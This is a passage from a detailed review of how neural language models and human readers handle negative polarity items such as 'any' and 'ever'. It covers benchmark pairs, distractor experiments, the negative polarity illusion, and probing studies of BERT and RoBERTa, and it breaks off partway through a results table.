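Two faults recurred in English. Many pairs with "anyone" did not work because of the free-choice reading. Removing the negation from "She doesn't talk to anyone" leaves "She talks to anyone", which is acceptable if it means that she will talk to any person at all. The team dropped "anyone" from the benchmark. The other fault came from replacing "without" with "with". This works before a noun, as in "*with any sense of shame at all". But it turns "without saying anything" into "*with saying anything", which is wrong even with "a word" in place of "anything". The team limited the replacement to phrases with a noun, and corrected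 or discarded the other faulty pairs that the reviewers had found.

Some of the remaining pairs may be easier than they appear. One contrasts "I had hardly ever spoken to him before" with "*I had easily ever spoken to him before". But "I had easily spoken to him before" is strange too, so a model could get the pair right without having learned where "ever" is allowed. The same problem can arise when the edit only deletes a word. "It suddenly did seem to matter anymore" is unacceptable because of "anymore", but "did seem" is unusual on its own.

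In Jumelet and Hupkes's data, the unedited wording scored higher 92.7% of the time even when the NPI was not counted. BLiMPPI also compares natural sentences with edited ones and scores whole sentences, so an unknown part of the 97.9% may come from the model's preference for natural wording. Sentence length does not seem to be responsible, since accuracy was slightly higher when the edit replaced the licensor (93.1%) than when it deleted the licensor and shortened the sentence (90.8%). Making the same edit in a version of the sentence without the NPI, as Jumelet and Hupkes did, would separate the preference for natural wording from the effect of the NPI.

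### Environments without a test

BLiMPPI has no pairs for conditionals or comparatives. Güven and colleagues left them out because no simple edit removes the licensor and leaves everything else intact. Deleting "if" from "If she ever calls, tell me" gives "She ever calls, tell me", which would be ungrammatical even without "ever". Such pairs can be built with templates, and Warstadt and colleagues did include conditionals in their tests of BERT, but people accepted supposedly unacceptable NPIs most often in those sentences.

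The gap matters because conditionals and comparatives contain no negative word. A model that had just learned to expect "ever" near words like "not", "nobody" and "hardly" would do badly on them. It could still score well on BLiMPPI, where 10,014 of the 12,866 pairs come from languages with negative concord. Questions, superlatives and "only" appear in the benchmark, but mostly in the 12 other languages.

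The edits also remove or replace a licensor but never move it, so a model can usually pass by detecting a suitable licensor anywhere in the sentence. That is not enough for pairs like the one about the turtles, in which both sentences contain "not" and only its position differs.

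## Does a negation in the wrong place mislead models?

A distractor is a negative word placed where it cannot license the NPI. Sentences with distractors can show whether a model has learned the structural rule or merely predicts "any" and "ever" after a negative word. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) used four versions of each sentence to distinguish these cases in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*.

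| Short name | Sentence | Structural rule | "Some negative word came earlier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No … the | No managers that respected the guard have had any luck. | acceptable | acceptable |
| The … no | *The managers that respected no guard have had any luck. | unacceptable | acceptable |
| The … the | *The managers that respected the guard have had any luck. | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| No … no | No managers that respected no guard have had any luck. | acceptable | acceptable |

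"No" before "managers" makes the whole subject negative, and the subject c-commands "any". "No" before "guard" is inside the relative clause that describes the managers, so it c-commands nothing outside that clause. The two rules therefore differ only on "The … no". That sentence contains the same words as "No … the", so a model can't tell them apart by checking which words are present. The distractor is also closer to "any" than the real licensor is, so a preference for nearby words would lead a model to the wrong answer. In BLiMP's set with the misplaced "not", however, the correct "not" is right beside "ever", and some of GPT-2's 95% may come from the familiarity of "not ever".

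In this design, both acceptable sentences begin with "No", so a model could get all four right by looking only at the first word.

### Results from 2018 to 2020

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 pairs of sentences from templates, including two sets with "ever". They trained an LSTM on 90 million words of Wikipedia. A second LSTM also learned to predict a label describing how each word combines with its neighbors. People recruited online saw both sentences and chose the more acceptable one. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by the models and by people.

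| Pair | 5-gram | LSTM | LSTM with labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No / *Most students have ever lived here | 6 | 40 | 48 | 98 |
| No authors that the security guards like / *The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous | 60 | 41 | 73 | 81 |

These scores are hard to interpret because they compare the probabilities of whole sentences. The 5-gram model probably failed on the sentences about students because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". Phrase frequency helped it on the sentences about authors, since "that the" is more common than "that no". The 73% may be partly due to the same effect. Marvin and Linzen also looked at the probability of each word and found that the plain LSTM did seem to distinguish the two sentences once it reached "ever", but the difference was too small to outweigh the differences at other words.

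Measuring surprisal at the NPI alone avoids this problem. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) did this in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, with 26 sets of sentences like "*The bill that no senator likes has ever found support". They tested two existing English LSTMs, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on a much larger corpus. A "no" in the correct position lowered the surprisal of "any" and "ever" in both models. But so did a "no" in the relative clause, and its effect was at least as strong, according to a later paper by some of the same researchers. The LSTMs had learned that NPIs go with negative words, but apparently not where the negative word has to be.

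Futrell and colleagues found much the same in Japanese, where the NPI comes before the negation. "Shika" attaches to a noun and requires a negative verb later in the same clause, so "bus-shika" followed by "didn't come" means "only the bus came". An LSTM trained on Japanese Wikipedia generally predicted a negative verb after "shika". But when "shika" was in a subordinate clause whose verb was positive, the model then predicted a negative verb in the main clause, where negation cannot license "shika".

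Would a model do better if its training included sentence structure? Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies*, trained three models on the same 950,000 or so words of newspaper text:

- an ordinary LSTM, which received only the words;
- an "ActionLSTM", which also learned to predict where each phrase begins and ends;
- a recurrent neural network grammar, which predicts the phrases too and, on finishing one, combines its parts into a single vector.

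The last of these may have an advantage, because once it has combined "no senator that supported the measure" into one unit, the relative clause no longer separates the negative subject from the verb.

Wilcox and colleagues counted a model as correct if it gave the NPI a higher probability with "no" before "senator" than with "no" before "measure". For "ever", the grammar model scored 85% and the ActionLSTM 88%, both significantly better than the plain LSTM. The ActionLSTM did as well without combining phrases, so information about where phrases begin and end seems to have been enough. But "no" before "measure" still lowered the surprisal of "ever" in both models. None of the three models did better than chance on "any", although it occurred 727 times in the training text and "ever" only 123 times. Wilcox and colleagues suspect that free-choice "any" interfered.

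Hu and colleagues set a stricter standard. A model passes an item only if it meets three conditions at once, where P is the probability of the NPI in the named version of the sentence:

1. P(No … the) > P(The … the)
2. P(No … no) > P(The … no)
3. P(No … the) > P(The … no)

The first two conditions require the real licensor to make the polarity item more likely, first without a distractor and then with one. The third requires the item to be more likely when a single "no" is in the right place than when it is in the wrong one. A model that only checked for an earlier negative word would fail the second and third. Hu and colleagues give the chance of passing by luck as 5/32, or about 16%. But five of the 24 ways to order four probabilities meet all three conditions, so the figure should be about 21%.

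A model can meet the standard even if the distractor has some effect. Suppose "any" has a surprisal of 4 bits in both sentences that begin with "No", 7 bits in "The … no" and 10 bits in "The … the". The model passes, even though the misplaced "no" makes "any" eight times as probable as in "The … the".

Hu and colleagues trained models of several types on between 1 and 42 million words, and also tested five existing models. They report combined results for the four NPI sets and six sets on reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Most models did poorly on this group, including both of the English LSTMs from 2018. Two sizes of GPT-2, trained on far more text, did best. The type of model made little difference here, though it made a large difference on other kinds of grammar test. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because the NPI is optional. "No managers have had luck" is a complete sentence,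 so "no" is only weak evidence that "any" will follow.

### People make the same mistake

In Marvin and Linzen's test, people chose the wrong sentence about one time in five when there was a distractor and one time in fifty when there was none. Psycholinguists had known for years about this weakness, now called the negative polarity illusion. Drenhaus, Saddy and Frisch described it in German in 2005, and later experiments found it in English, Korean and Turkish.

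The standard English example is "*The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment". When people have to judge quickly, they accept this sentence more often than the same sentence with "the critics" in place of "no critics", though less often than a grammatical one. They also read "ever" faster in the "no critics" version. With unlimited time, they reject both versions.

Surprisingly, the illusion occurs only in certain sentences. The examples below follow the reviews in *Processing Sentences With Multiple Negations* (de-Dios-Flores, 2019) and *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (Zhang and Gibson, 2026).

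| Sentence | Illusion under time pressure? |
|---|---|
| *The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment. | yes |
| *The authors that the critics did not recommend have ever received acknowledgment. | no |
| *The authors that no critics recommended have received any acknowledgment. | no |
| *The authors that no critics recommended have, as the editor said, ever received a raise. | no |

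"Few" in the relative clause can also cause the illusion, but "never" does not. A good explanation has to account for the effects of word choice, distance and the time available.

### Memory, inference or reconstruction?

Vasishth and colleagues proposed in 2008 that the illusion comes from an error in retrieving the licensor from memory. On reaching "ever", a reader searches for an earlier word that is negative and c-commands "ever". The "no" in "no critics" is negative but doesn't c-command "ever", and the reader sometimes accepts this partial match. The account has trouble explaining why "not" in a relative clause, an equally good partial match, causes no illusion. It also has trouble explaining why a few extra words before the NPI removed the illusion, as Parker and Phillips found in 2016. They argued that the reader's memory of the relative clause changes. Shortly after the clause, its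 "no" is still available as a separate item, but the reader soon combines the clause into a single representation, and "no" can no longer interfere.

Other researchers attribute the illusion to an inference. "The red apples are sweet" can suggest that the other apples are not. Similarly, a statement about the authors that no critics recommended may suggest that the authors some critics did recommend have *not* received acknowledgment. This implied negation would license "ever". Xiang, Grove and Giannakidou (2013), in *Dependency-dependent interference*, defend this kind of account and argue that the illusion only superficially resembles the agreement mistake in "The key to the cabinets are". Zhang and Gibson object that "the authors that the critics did not recommend" invites the same contrast and should therefore cause the same illusion.

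A third proposal, from Orth and colleagues, is that readers mentally move the relative clause to a higher position, from which "no" can license "ever". Muller (2020) found no evidence that the illusion comes from giving "no" such a wide scope. Based on three experiments, Muller instead attributes the illusion to readers' difficulty in ignoring a nearby context that has the right kind of meaning to license "ever".

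de-Dios-Flores tested whether readers mistake "ever" for "never", which would make the sentence grammatical. If they do, they should find the sentence easy when it contains "never": "The authors that no critics recommended have never received acknowledgment". But they had trouble with this version in a timed judgment task, a reading task and even untimed ratings.

Zhang and Gibson think that readers misremember the determiners, the small words like "the" and "no" that introduce a noun. According to the theory they draw on, called lossy-context surprisal, people do not keep an exact record of a complicated sentence. They lose predictable words and fill them in again from what they know of the language. Somebody who has read "the authors that no critics recommended" may therefore remember "no authors that the critics recommended", which does license "ever". In symbols, if m is what the reader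 remembers and c stands for each wording that might have produced that memory:

P(ever | m) = Σ P(c | m) × P(ever | c)

Even a small chance that a reader confuses the actual wording with the swapped one can greatly lower the surprisal of "ever". Suppose the probability of "ever" is 0.0002 after the actual wording and 0.2 after the swapped one. For a reader with perfect memory, the surprisal is 12.3 bits. If the reader gives the swapped wording a 10% chance, the probability rises to about 0.02 and the surprisal falls to 5.6 bits. A swap changes nothing in the version with "the" in both places.

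The account explains why "not" doesn't cause the illusion, since a reader is unlikely to swap "the" with a "not" that belongs to a verb. It also makes the new prediction that the illusion should be stronger when the two determiners are more alike and so easier to confuse.

### "Many authors that few critics recommended"

Zhang and Gibson measured how alike two determiners are by comparing the words' vectors in GloVe, fastText and BERT. They averaged the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, across the three. "Few" and "many" scored 0.83 and "few" and "most" 0.72, while "no" and "the" scored only 0.52.

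They then ran six experiments with about 50 people in each. Every participant rated 36 test sentences and 72 fillers for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 7, without a time limit. Each experiment compared a new pair of determiners with the standard pair, "the" and "no".

The size of the illusion is the estimated difference in acceptability between a sentence like "*Many authors that few critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment" and a control with no negative determiner, in standard deviations of an underlying acceptability scale. A positive number means an illusion.

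| Determiners, in order | Estimated illusion | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Many … few | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
| Most … few | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| All … few | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.43 |
| The … few | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.35 |
| All … no | 0.02 | −0.19 to 0.23 |
| Many … no | 0.01 | −0.22 to 0.25 |

Only the first two pairs met Zhang and Gibson's criterion for an illusion. The standard pair did not meet it in any of the six experiments, and in three of them people rated "The authors that no critics recommended have ever" clearly below the control. So "many" and "few" produce an illusion that persists when people read carefully, which earlier experiments with "the" and "no" had not found.

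Similarity and the size of the illusion had a correlation of 0.88 across the seven pairs. Zhang and Gibson treat this only as a description, because seven pairs are too few for a proper test. All four pairs with "few" also have larger estimated illusions than both new pairs with "no", so part of the effect may be due to "few" rather than similarity. The order among the pairs with "few" is better evidence for the theory, although the intervals overlap a good deal.

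### Are models misled by the same words?

Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 32 sets of sentences from an experiment with people, such as "*The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". They compared this sentence with a control containing "the villager", and also tried "did not", "didn't" and "never" in the relative clause. They measured the surprisal of "ever" and the perplexity of the whole sentence. For the two masked models, they used a substitute for perplexity.

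All four models scored the grammatical sentences better than the controls on both measures. The table shows which models also scored the sentences with the distractor significantly better than the controls, which counts as an illusion.

| Negation in the relative clause | People | Models, by surprisal of "ever" | Models, by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | illusion | all four | none |
| did not | none | none | RoBERTa, GPT-2 |
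| didn't | none | none | all four |
| never | none | all four | RoBERTa |

Zhang and colleagues leave the disagreement between the measures for future work, but some of it probably comes from words other than "ever". "No villager" is a less likely phrase than "the villager", which raises the perplexity of the illusion sentence and can hide lower surprisal at "ever". Adding "didn't" may lower perplexity, because it makes the sentence longer and some of the added tokens are easy to predict. Surprisal at "ever" is the better guide here, and by that measure the models matched people on three of the four negations, all but "never".

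Shin, Yi and Song (2023), in *Investigating a neural language model's replicability of psycholinguistic experiments*, measured how much a misplaced "no" affects BERT, using 150 sets of sentences. The average surprisal of "ever" was 12.2 with no negation, 10.6 with "no" in the relative clause, and 1.3 with "no" in the correct position. The correctly placed "no" lowered surprisal by 10.9, about seven times as much as the 1.6 for the misplaced one.

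Shin and colleagues also hid the determiners instead of "ever", and measured how well "no" and "the" fitted each gap. "No" had a lower surprisal than "the" at the start of the sentence (2.1 against 4.5), but a much higher one in the relative clause (9.0 against 2.6). BERT therefore used the presence of "ever" to predict a negation, and predicted it in the right place. This would be hard to explain if BERT had learned only that "no" and "ever" tend to occur in the same sentence.

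No one appears to have published a repeat of these comparisons on models from 2024 or later. BLiMPPI does not repeat them, because it never moves a licensor. The closest recent evidence concerns agreement mistakes like "The key to the cabinets are". *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested a range of transformers, the type of model that includes BERT and GPT-2. In sentences where the verb was inside a relative clause, most of the models showed the basic human error. But the models disagreed with each other on the finer contrasts, produced many effects that people do not show, and failed to predict human reading times.

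### Does a humanlike error count against a model?

For the LSTMs of 2018, the error is good evidence that they hadn't learned the structural rule, because "no" made "ever" more likely by about as much in the wrong place as in the right one. BERT's error is much weaker evidence, because a slight association between "no" and "ever" can affect the probability of "ever" even in a model that strongly prefers the correct structure.

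The same speakers who accept the sentence about the authors when they are in a hurry reject it when they have time, so an error need not mean ignorance of the rule. Marvin and Linzen therefore do not treat human accuracy as the most one should expect of a model, but they think comparing models with people is useful because similar errors may point to similar representations.

Similar errors can also have different causes, as Marvin and Linzen's results on agreement illustrate. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", the nearby noun "parents" might interfere with "swims", and the more distant "farmer" might interfere with "love". On such sentences, the LSTM was at chance on the main verb and 84% correct on the verb in the relative clause. People did better on the main verb (85%) than on the other (78%). The LSTM was more easily misled by a nearby noun, whereas people seem to have confused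 the two subjects.

The same caution applies to the negative polarity illusion. If Zhang and Gibson are right, people make the mistake because they lose track of which determiner came first. A transformer has no obvious counterpart, because it has access to the vectors of all the earlier words when it predicts "ever". Its error more likely comes from patterns in its training text. Some of those patterns may be human errors. If writers occasionally produce such sentences, a model that gives "ever" a slightly higher probability there is predicting text correctly.

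Whether the error is a fault thus depends partly on the purpose of the model. A model meant to simulate human reading should show the illusion, but only where people do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their four models were neither reliable imitations of people nor error-free judges of grammar. The result for "never" supports both conclusions, because "never" in a relative clause doesn't license "ever" and doesn't mislead people either.

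Two of the findings about people would make more demanding tests of models. A model that resembled human readers should show a stronger illusion with "many" and "few" than with "the" and "no", and the illusion should weaken when a few extra words come before "ever". A model that had learned only to predict "ever" after a negative word should not treat "many" differently from "the" at the start of the sentence.

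## Do models' internal representations mark the scope of negation?

After testing an LSTM's probabilities, Jumelet and Hupkes examined whether the vectors inside the model record where the scope of a negation begins and ends. A model's probabilities for "ever" show only whether a misplaced "no" affects its predictions.

### Labeling words from an LSTM's vectors

After each word, the LSTM's top layer contains a vector of 650 numbers, from which the model computes the probability of each possible next word. Jumelet and Hupkes trained a classifier to predict from this vector which of their five labels the word had. They used about 250,000 words from 32,000 sentences and kept a tenth of the data for testing. The classifier was linear, so it could only weight the numbers and add them up. The LSTM's output layer is also linear, so it could in principle use any information this classifier finds.

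The classifier labeled 89.7% of the words correctly, compared with 72.5% for a classifier trained on sums of GloVe vectors. On a set of 3,000 sentences, it labeled every word correctly in 56.8%, and the GloVe classifier did so in 22.1%. These sentences averaged about 16 words and punctuation marks. If the first classifier's errors had fallen on words at random, fewer than a fifth of sentences that long would have had none, so the errors must have clustered in a minority of sentences.

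The counts for the 3,000 sentences show which words were difficult:

| Correct label | Share of all words | Correct from LSTM vectors | Correct from GloVe sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the scope | 35% | 90.4% | 67.8% |
| licensor | 6% | 95.4% | 61.4% |
| inside the scope | 34% | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| NPI | 6% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| after the scope | 18% | 75.2% | 50.5% |

Much of this task is easy because every sentence contains a licensor and an NPI. A program could recognize those two words, label every word before the licensor "before" and label every other word after it "inside". It would be correct about 82% of the time without any information about where the scope ends. The GloVe sums are therefore a weak baseline, and the real test is whether the words after the scope are labeled correctly.

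The LSTM classifier's error rate was far higher on those words than on any others, although they account for only about 41% of its errors. It usually mislabeled them as inside the scope. Yet it correctly labeled 90.3% of the words immediately after the scope. Jumelet and Hupkes attribute most of the errors to long sentences in which the classifier mislabeled a large part of what followed the scope. The LSTM's vectors thus seem to mark the end of the scope fairly reliably, but that information fades later in the sentence. The boundary words themselves, which are commas and "and" in Jumelet and Hupkes's examples, may also explain some of the classifier's success at the boundary.

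### Traces of "not" in other words

Kletz and colleagues used probes to answer a simpler question about the sentence than which zone a word is in, then compared how often the answer was right for words in different zones. Because the probes never receive the linguists' zones during training, they cannot simply learn to reproduce them.

Celikkanat, Virpioja and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Traces of Passivization and Negation in Contextualized Representations*, had already shown that "not" affects the vectors of other words. They used pairs such as "The boy is playing the piano" and "The boy is not playing the piano". A linear classifier was trained to predict whether a sentence was negative from BERT's vector for one of its words. On pairs generated from templates, with vectors from the top layer, it was right 100% of the time from the verb, 92% from the subject and 90% from the object.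 The training and test sets contained different words, so it could not succeed by memorizing words. But the verb, subject and object of such a sentence are all inside the scope of the negation, so the experiment could not show whether the effect of "not" stops at the edge of the scope.

Kletz and colleagues extended the test to words anywhere in a sentence, using two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa. They used a probe to detect "not" from the vector of one random word. It was correct on 72.1% to 76.6% of new sentences, depending on the model.

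They then applied the probe to their test set of sentences in which "not" licenses an any-word. All of these sentences contain "not", so the accuracy for a zone is the percentage of its words from which the probe predicts a "not". A plain comparison of zones would be misleading because words inside the scope tend to be closer to "not", and accuracy fell steadily with distance from "not" in all four models.

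Kletz and colleagues therefore compared only words at the same distance. Take these two sentences:

- I **see** I don't know anyone here, I must leave.
- **The** guards did not see anyone.

The words in bold are both two positions before the negation, because the auxiliary counts as part of it. "See" is in the PRE zone, outside the negation scope, while "the" is in PRE-IN, inside it. If the model's vectors reflect the scope, the probe should detect "not" more often from words like "the" in the second sentence. After "not", the comparison is between IN and POST, and it starts at the third position because the shortest licensing scopes in the test set are two tokens long, so the first two tokens are always inside the scope.

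On average over 14 positions, the probe was 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate for words inside the negation scope than for words outside it. This difference appeared at almost every position and was statistically significant, but was small compared with the effect of distance. The difference was larger before "not" than after it.

Words at the same distance from "not" can be different parts of speech. The largest difference in the probe's results was immediately before "not". In "I went in early, not wanting anyone to see me", that position contains a comma, which is outside the scope because "wanting" has no subject of its own. In "The guards did not see anyone", it contains the auxiliary verb "did". The probe may detect a negation more easily from an auxiliary verb than from a comma, whatever the scope. Kletz and colleagues left the effect of part of speech to later work.

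### Predicting a hidden "any" or "some"

The trace of a nearby "not" need not have anything to do with NPIs. Kletz and colleagues' other probe addressed licensing more directly:

1. They collected sentences containing "any", "some" or one of their compounds, such as "anyone" and "someone", in equal numbers.
2. They hid that word from the model, so that it processed, for example, "Sam didn't find ___ books".
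3. They picked another word at random, such as "Sam", and gave its vector to the probe.
4. The probe had to predict whether the hidden word was an any-word or a some-word.

Kletz and colleagues trained the probe on 63,529 sentences. On new sentences, its accuracy was between 56.6% and 68.6%, which is not much better than guessing for the weakest model. They expected low scores because the random word often has no connection with the hidden one, many things besides "not" can license "any", and many contexts allow both "any" and "some", such as "Did you see ___ lemurs?"

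On the sentences where "not" licenses an any-word, the probe was again more accurate for words inside the scope of negation than for words outside it at the same distance from "not".

| | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting "not": accuracy on new sentences | 74.3 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| Detecting "not": advantage inside the scope | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
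| Predicting "any" or "some": accuracy on new sentences | 64.2 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 68.6 |
| Predicting "any" or "some": advantage inside the scope | 7.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 8.7 |

The advantage for the hidden word was large in BERT-base and RoBERTa-large but small in RoBERTa-base. Model size does not explain this pattern, since the advantage was smaller in BERT-large than in BERT-base.

Kletz and colleagues expected words in the IN zone to stand out, because in linguistic theory "not" licenses "any" only there. But words in PRE-IN, such as the subject, also had an advantage over words in PRE, so the relevant boundary was the edge of the negation scope.

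The one sign of a special role for the licensing scope came from RoBERTa-large, where accuracy had already fallen below 70% four positions before "not" in the PRE-IN zone but was still above 70% eight positions after "not" in the IN zone. Kletz and colleagues suggest that the trace of negation may be more robust in the licensing scope. But the hidden any-word is also in the IN zone, so other words there will often be closer to it than the subject is. The experiment controlled for distance from "not", but it didn't control for distance from the hidden word.

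The theory may also not predict a difference between the two zones. The rule that excludes "any" from the subject only restricts where "any" can appear. The vector for "guards" in "The guards did not see ___" could still contain a good deal of information about the hidden object, just as a person who hears "the guards did not" can expect "anyone" to follow. A more direct test would hide a word in the subject position and check whether the model's vectors favor "some" there.

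### "House", "often", "big" and "wrote"

The scope of a negation usually coincides with a clause. A model might therefore produce the same results without representing scope, if the vectors of words in a clause contain more information about each other than about words elsewhere.

Kletz and colleagues tested this, in RoBERTa-large only, with four words that have no scope in the relevant sense: "house", "often", "big" and "wrote". For each, they trained a probe to decide from another word's vector whether the sentence contained the target word. The probes were right between 75.2% and 81.2% of the time on new sentences, about as often as the probe for "not" (76.6%). So the vectors of other words carry no stronger trace of "not" than of an ordinary noun or verb.

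They then took 40,000 sentences containing each target word and compared words in the same clause with words in other clauses, up to eight positions from the target.

| Target word | Accuracy in the same clause | Accuracy outside it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| often | 82.0 | 76.5 | 5.5 |
| house | 83.7 | 79.0 | 4.7 |
| wrote | 85.7 | 82.4 | 3.3 |
| big | 80.5 | 79.4 | 1.1 |

Three of the four differences are larger than the 2.6 points for "not" in the same model. The comparison is not exact, because the negation scope excludes conjoined clauses and parentheses that the ordinary definition of a clause includes. But the comparison removes the main reason to think that the advantage for "not" reflects negation in particular. Kletz and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge of negation scope may be a special case of its knowledge of clause boundaries.

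This control covers only the detection of "not". In RoBERTa-large, the advantage in predicting a hidden "any" or "some" was 8.7 points, larger than for any of the four target words. Nobody ran a matching control for this result. A suitable one would hide some other word that depends on its clause, such as "is" or "are", and check whether words in the same clause also predict it better. Without such a control, we don't know whether the larger effect has anything to do with licensing.

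Sentences where the scope of negation differs from the clause would separate the two explanations better. In "She called not long ago", the negation affects only "long ago", although "she" and "called" are in the same clause. If the vectors mark negation scope, the trace of "not" should be weaker in "called" than in "ago", even at the same distance from "not". In "I don't think he has any", the effect of "not" extends into the clause "he has any". The experiments used "not" only to modify verbs, which excluded the first kind of sentence, and they did not analyze the second kind separately.

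### Attention heads that point to the negation

Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, looked for the scope without training a probe, in another part of the model called the attention heads. BERT and RoBERTa update each word's vector by mixing in information from other words, and the attention heads determine how much each of those words contributes. BERT-base has 144 heads. Zhao and Bethard suspected that some heads connect the words in a negation's scope to the negative word. For each head, they counted a word as in scope if, when updating its vector, the head gave the largest weight to the negative word. They then compared the results with scopes that human annotators had marked in Sherlock Holmes stories.

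Most heads did badly, but one stood out. It picked out 41.5% of the words in scope, and 76.2% of the words it picked out were correct. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 53.8. That is only slightly better than the 50.7 from marking every word as in scope, though the head was far more selective. Its weights depended much more on whether a word was in scope than on the word's distance from the negation. It was also the best head on a collection of reviews annotated under different rules.

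The best heads in BERT-large and both sizes of RoBERTa scored only between 31.1 and 41.0. This does not mean that those models lack the information, since all four models reached F1 scores above 92 when Zhao and Bethard trained them further to mark negation scopes. As a control, they trained copies of the models on a meaningless task in which each vocabulary word was arbitrarily labeled "in" or "out". Training on real scopes improved the heads more than the control did in the two smaller models but not in the two larger ones, which marked the scopes at least as well. The larger models must therefore have relied mainly on something other than the attention pattern that Zhao and Bethard were looking for.

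### What a probe can prove

A model may never use the information that a probe finds in its vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that vectors can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step needs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probes that recover the correct answer to a question from a model's vectors even when the model answers wrongly.

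A probe can also succeed because of its own learning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarizes criticisms that results depend on how powerful the probe is and how much data it has, and that high scores often come from superficial cues in the surrounding words. Kletz and colleagues used probes with two hidden layers of 450 units each, which are more powerful than a linear classifier. But smaller versions were nearly as accurate, so probe size probably matters little to their results.

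Warstadt and colleagues suspect that their baseline without word order could detect licensors because these words occur near the same NPIs and therefore have similar GloVe vectors. They suspect that BERT's success may rest on a similar superficial cue. Detecting whether an NPI is in a licensor's scope requires at least some information about word order, and BERT's vectors did better than GloVe's on that task.

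Comparing zones gives some protection from these problems. If a probe had learned only that certain sentences are likely to contain "not", there would be no obvious reason for it to do better inside the scope than outside it at the same distance. But the comparison protects only against cues that are equally common in both zones, and the comma before "not wanting" shows that some cues are more common in one zone than the other.

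A failed probe proves even less. The information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and observe the output. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025) did this with BERT-large in *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*. They trained a small network, the "Negator", to turn the vector for "buy" in "Sam will buy a new car" into the one BERT would compute in "Sam will not buy a new car". The Negator also worked on verbs absent from its training data. In 81.5% of cases, BERT's top predicted word was the same for the converted vector as for the real negative one. As a further check on the Negator, they trained a probe to tell from a verb's vector whether the verb was negated. The probe was right about 96% of the time on BERT's own vectors.

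The information that the Negator changes affects BERT's predictions. Given "Birds cannot ___", BERT-large assigned "fly" a probability of 76%. After the team applied the Negator to the vector at the gap, "fly" was still the first choice, but its probability fell to 33%. BERT sometimes gives the same first answer with and without "not", and the Negator reduced the share of such cases by 8 to 16 percentage points across four sets of factual sentences. Applying it five times reduced the share much further but produced completions such as "Birds cannot property", so the Negator evidently changes more than polarity.

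Unlike a second negation in logic, the Negator did not cancel an existing negation. When it was applied to the vectors of verbs that were already negated, the probe classified 99.9% of the resulting vectors as negative. In BERT-large, the Negator seems to push vectors in one direction along a scale of polarity rather than switch them between affirmative and negative.

This intervention applies to a verb or a gap in a negated clause, not to the edge of the scope. Nobody has yet erased the difference between a model's representations of, for example, PRE and PRE-IN words and measured whether the probability of "any" changes. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses causal interventions to study NPI licensing but does not compare the four zones.

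### Left-to-right models

The full four-zone comparison makes sense only for masked models such as BERT and RoBERTa. In a left-to-right transformer, a causal mask blocks attention to later positions, so "not" cannot affect the representations of the words before it. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) relies on this mask in its experiments on negation, testing some vectors at a position that has no access to a later negation.

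Comparing PRE with PRE-IN words in such a model would therefore give no information about scope. That leaves only the comparison between IN and POST words, which showed the smaller difference when Kletz and colleagues tested for the presence of "not".

This limitation makes left-to-right models useful as a baseline. If a probe could predict "not" from such a model's representations of the preceding words, it would have to rely on which words usually come before a negation. Its score would estimate how much such clues contribute, and could be subtracted from a masked model's score.

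Kletz and colleagues first published their comparison in 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated it on newer models, even for the two zones where it is possible. In the closest recent work, *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced how the effect of "not" moves through two left-to-right models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They found that attention first moves information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". In the middle layers, attention then carries a representation of "not an amphibian" to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

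Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a similar indirect route in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another sentence to see whether the output changes. In questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", the direct connection from "not" to the end of the prompt had little effect. Most of the effect of "not" passed through other words, first of all those that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of".

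In both examples, the words that receive the information come after "not" and are inside its scope. We would expect this whether the information follows the scope or simply goes to the next important word. Neither study compares these words with equally distant ones outside the scope.

### Asking a model to mark the scope

A model that can follow a pattern from examples can mark the scope of negation without a probe. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* with GPT-J-6B, an older model, and the more recent Qwen3-4B. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new sentence, but no instructions. Tags around the negative word identified which negation was meant. The sentences came from reviews in which people had annotated the scope, and the study used only sentences whose scope followed the negation.

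For "I do not call customer service often", the annotated scope is "call customer service often". It excludes "I", so it corresponds to the IN zone rather than the whole negation scope as Kletz and colleagues define it. The models had to answer in one of four formats. The table compares their accuracy with that of a simple rule that treats everything up to the end of the sentence as the scope.

| Required answer | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
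|---|---|---|---|
| the negation and the words in its scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
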